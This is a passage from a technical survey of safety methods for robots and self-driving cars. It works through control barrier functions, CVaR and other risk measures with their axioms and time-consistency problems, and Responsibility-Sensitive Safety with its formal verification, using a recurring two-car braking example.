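The constraint can also be impossible to satisfy. The robot that may approach a wall at 2 m/s from 2 m away must slow down at 2 m/s² to keep obeying the rule. If its brakes manage only 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 m to stop. The filter's optimisation problem then has no solution, and the robot hits the wall even though the filter approved its earlier commands. This happens because h is the distance alone, which isn't a valid CBF for a robot with weak brakes. Setting h = d − v² fixes this by including the speed. Full braking then keeps h from falling at any speed, and the robot may travel at no more than 1.4 m/s when it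 is 2 m from the wall.

Traffic can make the constraint infeasible even when h is valid. If a third car cuts in 15 m ahead at the same speed, h immediately drops from zero to −20, and the theorem no longer applies because it assumes the system starts inside the safe set. The usual version of α is also defined for negative values of h, and the constraint then requires h to increase. Ames and colleagues consider this useful in practice because the filter drives the system back to the safe set after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. Here, the rear car would slow down until it had regained its distance. Until then, it would be relying on the new front car not to brake hard.

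Model error is the most serious of these difficulties, because a proof about equations can be correct while the equations are wrong. For example, the condition assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but a real one updates at intervals. Suppose the wall-approaching robot uses α(h) = 20h and updates ten times a second. When it is 0.5 m from the wall, the rule permits a speed of 10 m/s. At that speed the robot would travel 1 m between updates, so it would hit the wall before the controller could slow it.

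Engineers can guard against model error in several ways. They can add a margin to each limit, which Singletary and colleagues say would have removed the overshoot on the F-16. They can treat the difference between the model and the machine as another disturbance with a known maximum, or use versions of the barrier condition that allow for inaccurate sensors. All of these methods require measuring how wrong the model can be. For the two cars, that means measuring how hard the rear car brakes with worn tyres on a wet road. If it brakes at 3 m/s² and the designer assumed 4, the 35 m gap is 17 m too short.

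## Safety as a limit on risk

The 35 m gap is needed only for an emergency stop, which happens in one braking event out of a hundred. A 10 m gap is enough for the other ninety-nine. A designer who thinks an extra 25 m is too much to keep for that one event can accept some possibility of a crash and limit it, but first has to decide what the limit applies to.

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue that neither the worst case nor the average is a good measure of a car's risk. A car whose goal is never to crash will stay in the garage, because every trip carries some possibility of a crash. The average is too lenient, since few passengers would be reassured to hear that the car doesn't crash on average. An engineer could keep the average and assign crashes an enormous cost, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that this easily turns into "cost function hacking". The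 engineer adjusts the cost until the car behaves well in the situations they thought of, and the car may still behave irrationally in others.

*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for a rescue robot. If the robot plans for the worst case, it may find no acceptable route through the rubble, and if it plans for the average case, it may get stuck. Both works take an approach between these extremes from finance, where banks have to decide how much money to hold against rare, large losses.

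### From a random cost to one number

A risk measure is a rule that turns a random cost Z into one number. Suppose a delivery robot does no damage on 95% of days, €1,000 of damage on 4% and €50,000 on 1%. Its expected cost is the average weighted by probability, 0.04 · 1,000 + 0.01 · 50,000 = €540 a day, and its worst-case cost is €50,000.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event:

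P[Z > c] ≤ ε.

If c is €2,000 and ε is 1%, the robot passes. Value at risk (VaR) expresses the same idea as an amount. It is the smallest cost that the robot exceeds with probability at most ε:

VaR_ε(Z) = min{ z : P[Z > z] ≤ ε }.

The robot's VaR at ε = 5% is zero, because it does damage on only 5% of days. Neither the chance constraint nor the VaR depends on how expensive the worst days are, so both would stay the same if the €50,000 accident cost €5 million.

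Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of outcomes:

CVaR_ε(Z) = (1/ε) ∫₀^ε VaR_τ(Z) dτ.

For the delivery robot, CVaR at ε = 5% is (0.04 · 1,000 + 0.01 · 50,000)/0.05 = €10,800. With the €5 million accident, it would be about €1 million. At ε = 1, the worst fraction includes every outcome, so CVaR equals the expected cost. As ε shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst-case cost. A designer can therefore choose ε to set CVaR anywhere between the two.

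CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same ε, so a designer who keeps CVaR_ε(Z) at or below zero also satisfies the chance constraint P[Z > 0] ≤ ε. It is convenient to compute as well. Akella and colleagues define it as the minimum over z of

z + E[max(0, Z − z)]/ε,

where E stands for the average. Here z is a trial threshold, and the second term charges for whatever exceeds it. For the delivery robot, z = 1,000 gives 1,000 + 0.01 · 49,000/0.05 = €10,800 again. This expression is convex in z, which means that it has no false minima in which an optimisation program could get stuck.

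Majumdar and Pavone accept that a chance constraint is suitable when the bad event either happens or doesn't. If all collisions are equally bad, it is enough to consider how likely a collision is. The constraint is a poor guide when some collisions dent a bumper and others kill people, because it doesn't account for severity.

### Six axioms for a deposit

To work out what makes a risk measure sensible, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a government office, the Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit a sum ρ(Z) large enough to convince the agency that the owner can cover the robot's future costs. A relaxed agency might require €540 for the delivery robot, and a very strict one €50,000. They argue that the deposits should satisfy six axioms whatever the agency's attitude to risk.

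| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A robot that never costs more than another doesn't need a larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A fixed fee of €100 adds €100 |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kZ) = k · ρ(Z) for k ≥ 0 | If every cost doubles, so does the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together need at most the sum of their separate deposits |
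| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | Two robots that fail in the same conditions get no discount |
| Law invariance | if Z and Z′ have the same distribution, then ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) | Only the probability of each cost matters, not the event that causes it |

The deposit only makes sense if costs are measured in money, which Majumdar and Pavone state as a starting assumption. Someone therefore has to assign a monetary value to injuries such as a broken leg before any of the six axioms can apply.

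By translation invariance, subtracting ρ(Z) from the costs leaves a risk of zero, so the deposit is the smallest sum that makes the task acceptable to the agency. Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity as a change of units, such as from euros to cents. But the axiom also applies to a robot that does a hundred times as much damage. If its owner can afford a bill of €50,000 but not one of €5 million, the agency could reasonably ask for more than a hundred times the deposit.

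VaR fails only one of the six, subadditivity. Take two robots, each with an independent 4% chance of causing €10,000 of damage in a day. At ε = 5%, each robot has a VaR of zero. The chance that at least one of them causes damage is 7.8%, so together they have a VaR of €10,000. An agency using VaR would require no deposit from two owners with one robot each, but €10,000 from one owner with both. With CVaR, the deposits would be €8,000 for each robot alone and €10,320 for the pair. The owner of both would deposit less than two separate owners combined, because both robots are unlikely to fail on the same day.

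### Two counterexamples

Many roboticists have measured risk as the average cost plus some multiple of its variance. Majumdar and Pavone test this measure on two controllers facing four equally likely disturbances.

| | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 2 | Disturbance 3 | Disturbance 4 | Mean + variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 |
| Second controller | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375 |

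The second controller is never cheaper, and under the first disturbance it costs twice as much. A robot that minimises mean plus variance still chooses it. Variance penalises any distance from the average, including a pleasant surprise, so the low cost of 1 counts against the first controller. This violates monotonicity, which is hard to give up, since nobody would pay more in some circumstances and save nothing in the others. (Majumdar and Pavone list law invariance as the only axiom that this measure satisfies. It also satisfies translation invariance, because a fixed fee raises the mean by the amount of the fee and leaves the variance unchanged.)

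Their second example concerns VaR at ε = 30%.

| | Probability 0.4 | Probability 0.4 | Probability 0.2 | VaR at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Second option | 1 | 1.99 | 10¹⁰ | 1.99 |

A robot using VaR chooses the second option, which has a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion, because its cost is a hundredth of a unit lower elsewhere. The size of the ten-billion cost doesn't affect the VaR because its probability is below 30%. CVaR at 30% is about 2.7 for the first option and 6.7 billion for the second.

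### Mixtures of CVaRs

CVaR satisfies all six axioms. A theorem from mathematical finance, which Majumdar and Pavone bring into robotics, describes every other measure that does. A risk measure satisfies the axioms if and only if it has the form

ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ CVaR_ε(Z) ν(dε),

where ν distributes a total weight of 1 over the possible values of ε. An agency could put half the weight on ε = 1 and half on ε = 5%, for example, and the delivery robot's deposit would then be (540 + 10,800)/2 = €5,670.

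The theorem also explains why the example is damaging to VaR, even though the example doesn't add two costs and so doesn't test subadditivity directly. Every CVaR, and every mixture of CVaRs, lies between the average cost and the worst-case cost. The first option has a worst-case cost of 3 and the second has an average cost of about two billion, so any measure that satisfies all six axioms must rate the first as less risky.

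But the expected cost and the worst case also satisfy all six axioms. Putting all the weight on ε = 1 gives the expected cost, and putting it all on ε = 0 gives the worst case, so the axioms still allow both measures that Majumdar and Pavone set out to improve on. The axioms rule out inconsistent kinds of caution but don't determine how cautious to be. That may be as much as axioms can do, since the right degree of caution depends on who bears the cost. A company with 100,000 delivery robots will have a daily cost per robot close to the average, whereas someone crossing the road meets one robot at a time and cannot spread the risk across a fleet. Majumdar and Pavone leave the choice to the application, and suggest that a robot might learn it from how people judge risk.

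They also show that every measure of this type equals the highest expected cost over a set of probability distributions, which gives some protection if the assumed probabilities are wrong.

Such arguments have influenced bank regulation. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. Majumdar and Pavone think regulators may one day require robots to use approved risk measures as well.

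Majumdar and Pavone ask, however, whether engineers should drop or replace two of the axioms on their list, subadditivity and comonotone additivity, for low-level control. Subadditivity assumes that one activity can hedge against another, which makes sense for a company with two robots. In low-level control, a humanoid robot may instead have to keep its torso upright while looking at a target, with a penalty for errors in each. It cannot do one of these without the other, so the deposits for the separate tasks, on the right-hand side of the subadditivity axiom, have no clear meaning.

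A similar problem arises when two robots get in each other's way. Subadditivity compares the risk of two costs added together with the risks of the two costs taken separately, and it assumes that neither robot's cost changes when the other is present. But two robots that share a narrow warehouse aisle can also collide with each other. An agency that used the axiom to justify a discount for the pair would be applying it to costs that leave out those collisions.

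### Plans that a robot abandons halfway

The axioms concern a single assessment, but a robot makes a series of decisions, and it can contradict itself if it uses CVaR for each one. Gagne and Dayan show this with a small decision tree in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021). The tree's numbers are rewards, so CVaR here means the average of the lowest outcomes, and a higher CVaR is better.

For example, a delivery robot sets out on its usual route. With probability 90% the route is clear and the robot earns 2. With probability 10% it is blocked, and the robot must choose between waiting, which earns 0, and a muddy detour, which earns 1 with probability 90% and loses 2 with probability 10%. The robot uses CVaR at ε = 10% throughout.

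| | Waiting | Detour | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes seen from the start | 10%: 0; 90%: 2 | 1%: −2; 9%: 1; 90%: 2 | |
| CVaR at the start | 0 | (0.01 · (−2) + 0.09 · 1)/0.1 = 0.7 | detour |
| CVaR at the blockage | 0 | −2 | waiting |

The robot leaves home planning to take the detour if the route is blocked. When it reaches the blockage, it decides against the detour, even though its plan already allowed for a blockage. At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those in which the route is blocked, so the robot in effect judges the detour by its average outcome. At the blockage, the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes are only those in which it gets stuck in the mud, so it judges the detour by those alone.

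Majumdar and Pavone define time consistency as a condition on how a robot assesses risk. If the robot would judge one situation less risky than another in every state it might reach at the next step, it must also judge that situation less risky now. In one of their examples, a robot violates this condition by rejecting a plan at the start that it would find acceptable in either possible next state. Such a robot might turn down a job because of a risk it would later judge acceptable.

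One remedy is to hold the robot to its original plan by changing ε along the way. In the delivery example, ε would rise from 10% at the start to 100% at the blockage. This makes the robot consistent, but it also takes more risk after bad luck. Gagne and Dayan simulated this on a grid with a goal on one side, an exit with a small loss on the other, and a large loss for falling off the bottom. With ε initially at 18%, the agent held to its plan kept heading for the goal even from the bottom row, where one slip meant the large loss. An agent that started in that row with ε at 18% would have headed for the exit.

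Majumdar and Pavone recommend assessing risk in nested steps instead:

ρ = Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + …)).

Here Z₀, Z₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, and each ρ measures risk one step ahead. The robot plans backwards from the end of the tree. At the blockage, waiting scores 0 and the detour scores −2, so the robot gives the blockage a value of 0 and plans from the start to wait there, and it has no reason to change that plan later.

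A nested CVaR is hard to interpret. The CVaR of the total cost at 10% is the average cost over the worst tenth of outcomes, which an agency can explain to an owner. A nested CVaR averages over the worst tenth of outcomes at one step, then over the worst tenth of those averages at the step before, and so on. The result is generally not the average over any stated share of outcomes.

Nesting risk assessments can also make an agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their tree with a chain of unlikely events after the blockage that ends in a loss of 5. The probability of this loss is one in a thousand at the blockage, and so one in ten thousand at the start. The measure averages over the worst 10% of outcomes, and the bad branch at each link has a probability of exactly 10%, so the loss of 5 passes unchanged back to the start. The agent then prefers a certain loss of 4. If a car recalculates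 ten times a second and nests its assessments over a whole journey, this effect could make it abandon the journey. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge the tension between consistency and interpretability, and leave open whether anyone can avoid it.

### CVaR in a barrier constraint

Controllers that run many times a second often avoid the problem by limiting the risk of each step separately. Researchers can do this with the barrier functions used for worst-case safety. There the controller had to keep the quantity

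H = ∇h · f(x,u) + α(h(x))

at zero or above whatever the disturbance did. If the disturbance is random then so is H, and the controller can require CVaR_ε(H) ≥ 0 instead, where the tail now consists of the lowest values of H. When H follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the requirement becomes

μ − κσ ≥ 0, with κ = φ(Φ⁻¹(ε))/ε,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ gives its quantiles. For ε = 5%, κ is about 2.06.

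The robot may drive at 2 m/s when it is 2 m from a wall. Suppose it is 2 m from a person instead, who drifts towards or away from it at a random velocity with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3 m/s. The robot's speed limit falls to 2 − 2.06 · 0.3, or about 1.4 m/s. If the designer assumed that the person might step towards the robot at 1.5 m/s at any moment, the worst-case condition would allow only 0.5 m/s.

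If H is normally distributed, however, CVaR adds little to a chance constraint. Requiring the mean of H to be at least 2.06 standard deviations above zero is equivalent to requiring that H be negative with a probability of at most about 2%, so a chance constraint with ε set to that probability would give the same controller. The two constraints differ in substance only when the distribution has an unusual tail, such as one that includes a rare catastrophe. H is also a poor measure of harm, because it describes how well the robot keeps to the barrier condition and its CVaR doesn't show how violent a collision would be.

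*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a robot crossing a crowd. Each obstacle continues forward with probability 60% or swerves left or right with probability 20% each, and its speed varies around each pattern according to a normal distribution. The controller imposes a separate CVaR constraint for each pattern, which keeps the optimisation problem simple enough to solve at each step. A neural network trained by trial and error proposes the robot's command and sets how much risk to accept from each obstacle and how much extra distance to keep.

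They tested it in simulation on a square of 12 m by 12 m with 20 moving obstacles, running 500 trials per method.

| Method | Trials in which the robot reached its goal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 57.0% |
| CVaR barrier function, fixed risk level | 54.6% |
| CVaR barrier function, risk level adjusted by a hand-written rule | 52.0% |
| Learned controller with an ordinary barrier function | 83.2% |
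| DiffCVaR | 97.0% |

CVaR with a fixed risk level did no better than the ordinary barrier function, so the improvement must come mostly from learning. A further experiment, in which Wang and colleagues switched off parts of DiffCVaR, supports this. With both the risk level and the extra distance fixed, the trained robot succeeded in 84.8% of trials. Learning only the risk level raised this to 85.4%, and learning only the distance raised it to 92.0%. The safety constraint may also have made trips longer. DiffCVaR's trips averaged 6.9 seconds in the main comparison, but 14.4 seconds in the further experiment at the same success rate. A version without the safety constraint averaged 6.4 seconds in the further experiment.

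The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If the total risk per step is at most b, the probability of completing K steps safely is at least (1 − b)^K. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of safety over 70 steps (seven seconds) would require b to be about 0.07%, but Wang and colleagues set it to 50%. Even under a tighter bound that they also prove, the guaranteed probability of a safe seven-second trip is less than one in a million. The software may also relax the constraint when no command satisfies it, and the simulator gives the controller the true probabilities of the obstacles' movements. The 97% is therefore evidence that the controller performs well in this simulator, but the guarantee explains almost none of that result.

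Liao and Yang (2026), in *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, use CVaR to stop a simulated 45-tonne mining truck from skidding. The barrier sets a limit of 8.6 degrees on the sideslip angle, which is the angle between where the truck points and where it is moving. The controller also uses the truck's measured movements to keep updating its estimate of the noise. During a double lane change at up to 54 km/h on patchy ground, the truck reached a sideslip of 64 degrees without a barrier, 20.5 with an ordinary barrier function, 18.2 with a worst-case version and 1.1 with the CVaR version.

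On a slippery, winding course at up to 72 km/h, the CVaR version again had the smallest sideslip, at 2.2 degrees against 3.8 for the worst-case version. Both versions stayed within the limit, but the worst-case version followed the path more closely, with a typical error of 0.93 m against 1.21 m. These results are hard to attribute to CVaR because the controllers also differ in other ways. When Liao and Yang turned off the continuous noise estimate, the CVaR version's typical error grew from 1.21 m to 86.8 m.

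Their guarantee also covers only a short time. At ε = 5%, they bound the probability of violating the barrier condition at about 2% per step and add these probabilities up over time. At 20 steps a second, the bound passes 100% after about two and a half seconds. They call the bound conservative and point out that the truck never crossed the boundary in their tests, but they tested only two courses. The sign of the safety margin κσ is also inconsistent. The derivation subtracts the margin, but the final optimisation problem adds it, which would loosen the constraint. This may be only a misprint, but a controller built from the printed problem would let the truck take more risk.

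Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) go beyond simulation in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, which reports underwater experiments with a risk-aware barrier function for a robot surrounded by an unknown number of moving objects. The controller represents its beliefs about the objects as a cloud of sample points and builds the barrier directly on those points.

### What a risk limit does to the two-car gap

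In the two-car scene, the emergency stop has a probability of exactly 1%. A chance constraint with ε = 1% therefore allows a crash in that case, so the 10 m gap that covers all gentler braking is enough. For ordinary braking at 2 m/s², the rear car needs only half a metre.

The 1% applies to each braking event, so a car that braked fifty times with these probabilities would have a 39% chance of at least one crash. The constraint also does not limit how severe a crash can be. With a 10 m gap, the rear car hits the front car 1.8 seconds after the front car starts to brake. The rear car is then moving at 14.6 m/s and the front car at 5.2 m/s, so they collide at about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h).

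A designer who cares about severity can limit the CVaR of the closing speed at impact, counted as zero if the cars don't touch, to 3 m/s at ε = 1%. The worst 1% of braking events are the emergency stops, so this CVaR is the closing speed in an emergency stop. For long gaps, the front car has already stopped when the rear car reaches it, and the impact speed v is given by v² = 280 − 8 · gap. Setting v to 3 m/s gives a gap of 33.9 m, only about a metre shorter than the worst case requires.

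Shorter gaps ought to fail, but the table shows that one of half a metre passes.

| Gap | Chance of contact | Average closing speed at impact | 1% CVaR of closing speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 10% | 0.21 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| 5 m | 10% | 0.25 m/s | 6.9 m/s |
| 10 m | 1% | 0.09 m/s | 9.4 m/s |
| 17 m | 1% | 0.12 m/s | 12.0 m/s |
| 34 m | 1% | 0.03 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| 35 m | 0% | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

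With a gap of half a metre, the cars touch about a third of a second after the front car starts an emergency stop, when their speeds still differ little. A longer gap gives the front car more time to slow down before the impact, so the closing speed rises until the gap reaches 17 m, where the front car has just stopped when it is hit. Extra distance makes the crash milder only beyond this point. A controller that started at 10 m and adjusted the gap in small steps to reduce its CVaR would move closer to the car in front.

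The average is even more misleading. At a 10 m gap it is only 0.09 m/s, because 99 harmless stops dilute one serious crash. The same dilution affects CVaR if ε is too large. At ε = 2%, half of the worst outcomes are emergency stops and half are stops without a crash, and among the longer gaps, those of at least 30.5 m meet the 3 m/s limit. At 5%, a 10 m gap passes, and at 10%, every gap does.

CVaR satisfies all six axioms at each of these settings, including when it approves the half-metre gap. The axioms govern how a risk measure turns a random cost into a number, so they can't correct a cost that leaves out part of what people care about. Here the cost leaves out everything after the cars first touch, although they are then still travelling at 72 and 62 km/h and the front one is braking hard. It also gives no weight to the contact itself, although a driver half a metre behind touches the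 car in front in one braking event out of ten.

The designer can repair this by keeping the 1% chance constraint alongside the CVaR limit, which excludes the half-metre gap and leaves about 34 m. Another option is to add a fixed 5 m/s to the closing speed for any contact. This would bring the gap back to 35 m, because even the gentlest contact in an emergency stop would then exceed the limit. The designer can also follow Majumdar and Pavone and express the cost in money, including repairs, injuries and whatever happens after the first contact. The gap will then depend on the prices.

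## Safety as following rules that keep a vehicle free of blame

Worst-case guarantees and risk limits count a crash the same way whether the car or someone else caused it. If a lorry runs into the back of a car waiting at a red light, the car has entered a forbidden state and added to its crash record, even though it could not have prevented the crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of driving rules that Mobileye published in 2017, distinguishes crashes that a car causes from those that others cause.

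Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with a car on a motorway, closely surrounded by other vehicles. If one of them swerves, the car in the middle has nowhere to go, so no driving rule can guarantee that nobody will hit it. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and is careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

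### The duty of care as a formula

The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, the law of compensation for harm. This duty requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could hurt others. Tort law doesn't define "reasonable" in metres or seconds. Courts decide what it means case by case after accidents, and the meaning changes with society's expectations. Drivers can't allow for the worst that anyone could do, so they make reasonable assumptions about the worst case. RSS expresses one set of such assumptions as mathematics, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present it as an interpretation of the duty of care.

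They require any interpretation of the law to be sound, useful and efficiently verifiable. A sound interpretation agrees with how people understand the law. A useful one doesn't make the car block traffic or confuse other drivers. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust their speed would be very careful, but might never get into a busy lane. An efficiently verifiable interpretation lets engineers prove that a car follows it. This is hard because an action that looks innocent now could lead, many seconds later, to a crash that is the car's fault, and nobody can check every possible future.

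Only the third demand is purely mathematical. The argument for the first demand, that RSS match the law, includes a proof that no collisions occur if all road users follow RSS. But a rule that all cars must stay parked would also prevent collisions, so the proof can't show that RSS matches the law.

The model formalises five common-sense rules.

| Common-sense rule | Main idea of the formal version |
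|---|---|
| Don't hit someone from behind | A minimum distance to the car in front, and a duty to brake when the gap falls below it |
| Don't cut in recklessly | A minimum sideways distance, and a duty to stop moving sideways when the gap falls below it |
| Right of way is given, not taken | A car with priority must still brake for someone already in its path if it has enough room |
| Be careful where visibility is limited | A car must allow for hidden road users who move at any reasonable speed |
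| If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must | A duty to take evasive action when somebody else breaks the rules |

### Safe distance, danger and blame

RSS defines one safe distance along the lane and another across it. The distance along the lane is safe if the rear car would avoid a collision even if the front car braked as hard as can reasonably be expected and the rear car accelerated throughout its response time before braking at a stated minimum rate. The distance across the lane is safe if both cars could drift towards each other during the response time, then correct course, and still have a small margin between them.

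A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both along the lane and sideways. Cars driving side by side are too close along the lane, but they are not in danger as long as they keep a safe sideways distance.

The danger threshold is the moment the current period of danger began. In some formulations it is called the blame time, because it determines what each car has to do. Just before that moment, at least one of the two distances was still safe, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the distance along the lane, the rear car must brake at the minimum rate or harder once its response time is over, until the distance is safe again, and the front car must not brake harder than the assumed maximum. If it was the sideways distance, a car moving sideways towards the other must stop doing so. If the cars crash, a car that failed to make its proper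 response is responsible.

In the earlier example, a third car cuts in 15 m ahead of the rear car at the same speed. The two cars were already too close along the lane, but they were safely apart sideways until the third car moved over. The danger began sideways, so the third car had to stop moving over. If the rear car had instead closed up to 15 m from behind, the danger would have begun along the lane and the rear car would be at fault. Both cases end with the same positions and speeds, so a barrier function gives them the same value, but RSS assigns blame by how the cars got there.

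After the cut-in, the fifth rule still requires the rear car to restore a safe distance if it can do so without breaking its other duties.

### The safe gap between the two cars

The minimum safe distance along the lane is

d = v_r·T + ½·a·T² + (v_r + a·T)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, T is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the rate at which it will brake at least, and B is the hardest the front car will brake.

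Like the earlier barrier function, the formula compares stopping distances, but it allows for the rear car speeding up to v_r + a·T before it brakes. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on and the gap only shrinks, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

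The two-car scene gives every number except a. If the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during its half-second response time, the distance breaks down as follows.

| Assumption | Metres |
|---|---|
| The rear car travels at 20 m/s for 0.5 s | +10 |
| It accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time | +0.25 |
| It brakes from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² | +50 |
| It has reached 21 m/s when it starts to brake | +5.125 |
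| The front car stops from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² | −25 |
| Safe distance | 40.375 |

The worst-case barrier function gave a gap of 35 m on the assumption that the rear car would hold its speed until it braked. Allowing for acceleration adds 5.4 m, of which 25 cm is extra distance covered during the half second and the rest is extra braking distance, because the car starts braking at a speed 1 m/s higher. A lane of 5 m cars keeping the longer gap would carry about 1,590 cars an hour instead of 1,800.

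A 10 m gap is dangerous under RSS, even though a 1% chance constraint allows it. The rear car must brake until it has restored a safe distance. If it doesn't, and the front car makes an emergency stop, the rear car is to blame for the crash, however rare such stops are.

The parameters also determine who is at fault when an assumption fails. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car needs a gap of 45.4 m and may hit the front car if it kept only 40.4 m. The definition then makes the front driver responsible for braking too hard, even if a child had run into the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, since a larger B covers more emergencies but makes cars leave larger gaps.

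The formula works only if the front car's hardest braking exceeds the rear car's minimum braking. Suppose a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² without delay approaches a lorry at 10 m/s that can manage only 2 m/s². Each would need 25 m to stop, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car needs a gap of 8.3 m, because it is still faster than the lorry for the first 1.7 seconds of braking. The published proof states this condition, but the condition needs attention in practice because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also suggest a higher minimum braking rate for robotic cars than for human drivers.

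### Why nobody crashes if everyone complies

The proof for two cars in one lane divides time into stretches that each begin and end with a safe distance. The first begins when the rear car moves off, which the rules allow only if the distance is safe. If the distance later becomes unsafe, the rear car makes its proper response, and by the definition of the safe distance it can't reach the front car while doing so. Either the distance becomes safe again, or the rear car stops and waits until it does. Both outcomes restore the starting conditions, so the same argument covers every later stretch.

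This part of the proof requires only that the front driver brake no harder than the assumed maximum and not drive backwards.

Under RSS, each car works out its duty towards every other car separately and obeys the strictest one. This works only if the duties never contradict each other. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, a car between a tailgater and a braking lorry would have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

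Hidden road users need a separate argument. A car may assume that these road users move at reasonable speeds and have followed the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this assumption is enough by starting with road users 10 cm apart, who must be able to see each other, and extending the claim to greater distances. They reason that if two road users can't see each other, a third must be between them, and it is responding properly to both. The printed proof covers only views blocked by another road user, although their first example of a hidden danger is a junction behind a building.

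When somebody breaks the rules, a crash may have no culprit. Suppose the front car in the scene is heading for a stationary car and swerves around it at the last moment. The rear car, 40.4 m behind, suddenly faces the stationary car and needs 65.4 m to stop at its ordinary braking rate. It must swerve or brake harder if that would avoid the crash, but it may not be able to. The rear car was entitled to assume that the front car was keeping a safe distance, and the front car took no part in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear here.

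### What logicians found when they checked the model

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, restates RSS in terms of program verification, in which computer scientists prove that a program will run without error if a certain precondition holds before it starts. In his version, each RSS rule pairs a precondition that the car can check immediately, such as the safe distance, with a proper response, which serves as the program. The car can therefore establish its future safety by checking a present condition. Each driving scenario needs its own pair and its own proof.

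Hasuo also requires a car making its proper response to obey the five common-sense rules, since other cars rely on it to do so. As in a contract, each car must meet its own obligations and may assume that the others meet theirs. In the simplest case, two cars in one lane, Hasuo proves that no collision occurs. Even there, he can argue only informally that the response is responsible, because the common-sense rules have no formal definition. He argues that the first and fifth rules follow from the absence of a collision and that the other three don't apply to the scene.

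Hasuo's proof does not cover a front car stopped dead by a comet, much as the 35 m gap did not cover one that runs into a stationary lorry. Under RSS, excluding a case also means judging who is at fault, and nobody would blame the rear driver for failing to expect a comet. Hasuo thinks manufacturers need this kind of clarity because they now face liability without known limits, and he mentions that RSS is used in work towards the standard IEEE 2846.

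Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the proof by computer using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their model lets each car choose any acceleration within its limits while the distance is safe, and requires the proper response otherwise, so the result covers every control program that stays within those bounds. The key was to find a condition that remains true throughout the drive. They chose the condition that if both cars braked now, the rear one at its minimum rate and the front one at its maximum, the rear car would stop short of the front car. From this they proved that two cars never collide, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other.

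They also proved that the safe distance is the shortest possible. If the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. Reducing the 40.375 m therefore requires changing one of the assumptions. Strauss and Mitsch left the rules for sideways motion for later work, because the proof for motion along the lane relies on a car stopping to change gear before it reverses direction, and a car can switch from drifting left to drifting right without doing so.

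The same software can monitor an unverified controller. In one simulation, the rear car ran a faulty program that kept accelerating for one step too long. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash.

Their model assumes that each car knows the other's exact position and speed whenever it makes a decision. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues had already asked what happens if cars see each other with a delay, in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018). They point out that RSS allows for the time a car takes to respond to a danger, but assumes that the car notices the danger instantly. With delayed observations, two cars can disagree about when the danger began.

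In the two-car scene, suppose the gap is exactly 40.4 m when the front car makes an emergency stop, and the rear car's perception of the road lags by 0.2 s. The rear car then takes its permitted 0.5 s to respond, so it accelerates for 0.7 s before braking. It would need a gap of 46.7 m to avoid a collision, so it hits the front car at about 7 m/s. The rear car is to blame according to the front car's record, which shows a response time of 0.7 s, but not according to its own record, which shows the permitted 0.5 s.

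A designer can prevent this crash by counting the sensing delay as part of the response time, which requires a longer gap, but the problem with assigning blame is more general. Roohi and colleagues note that a car that follows the rules is, by definition, never responsible for a crash. This would hold even if the rules prevented no crashes. RSS therefore also needs a proof that every crash has at least one responsible party. They leave open whether this is true when observations are delayed, but their informal argument suggests it is not, because they expect that cars can follow the rules on delayed information and still collide. They could not express the question in any of the nine automatic verification tools they examined.

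### Traffic rules in temporal logic

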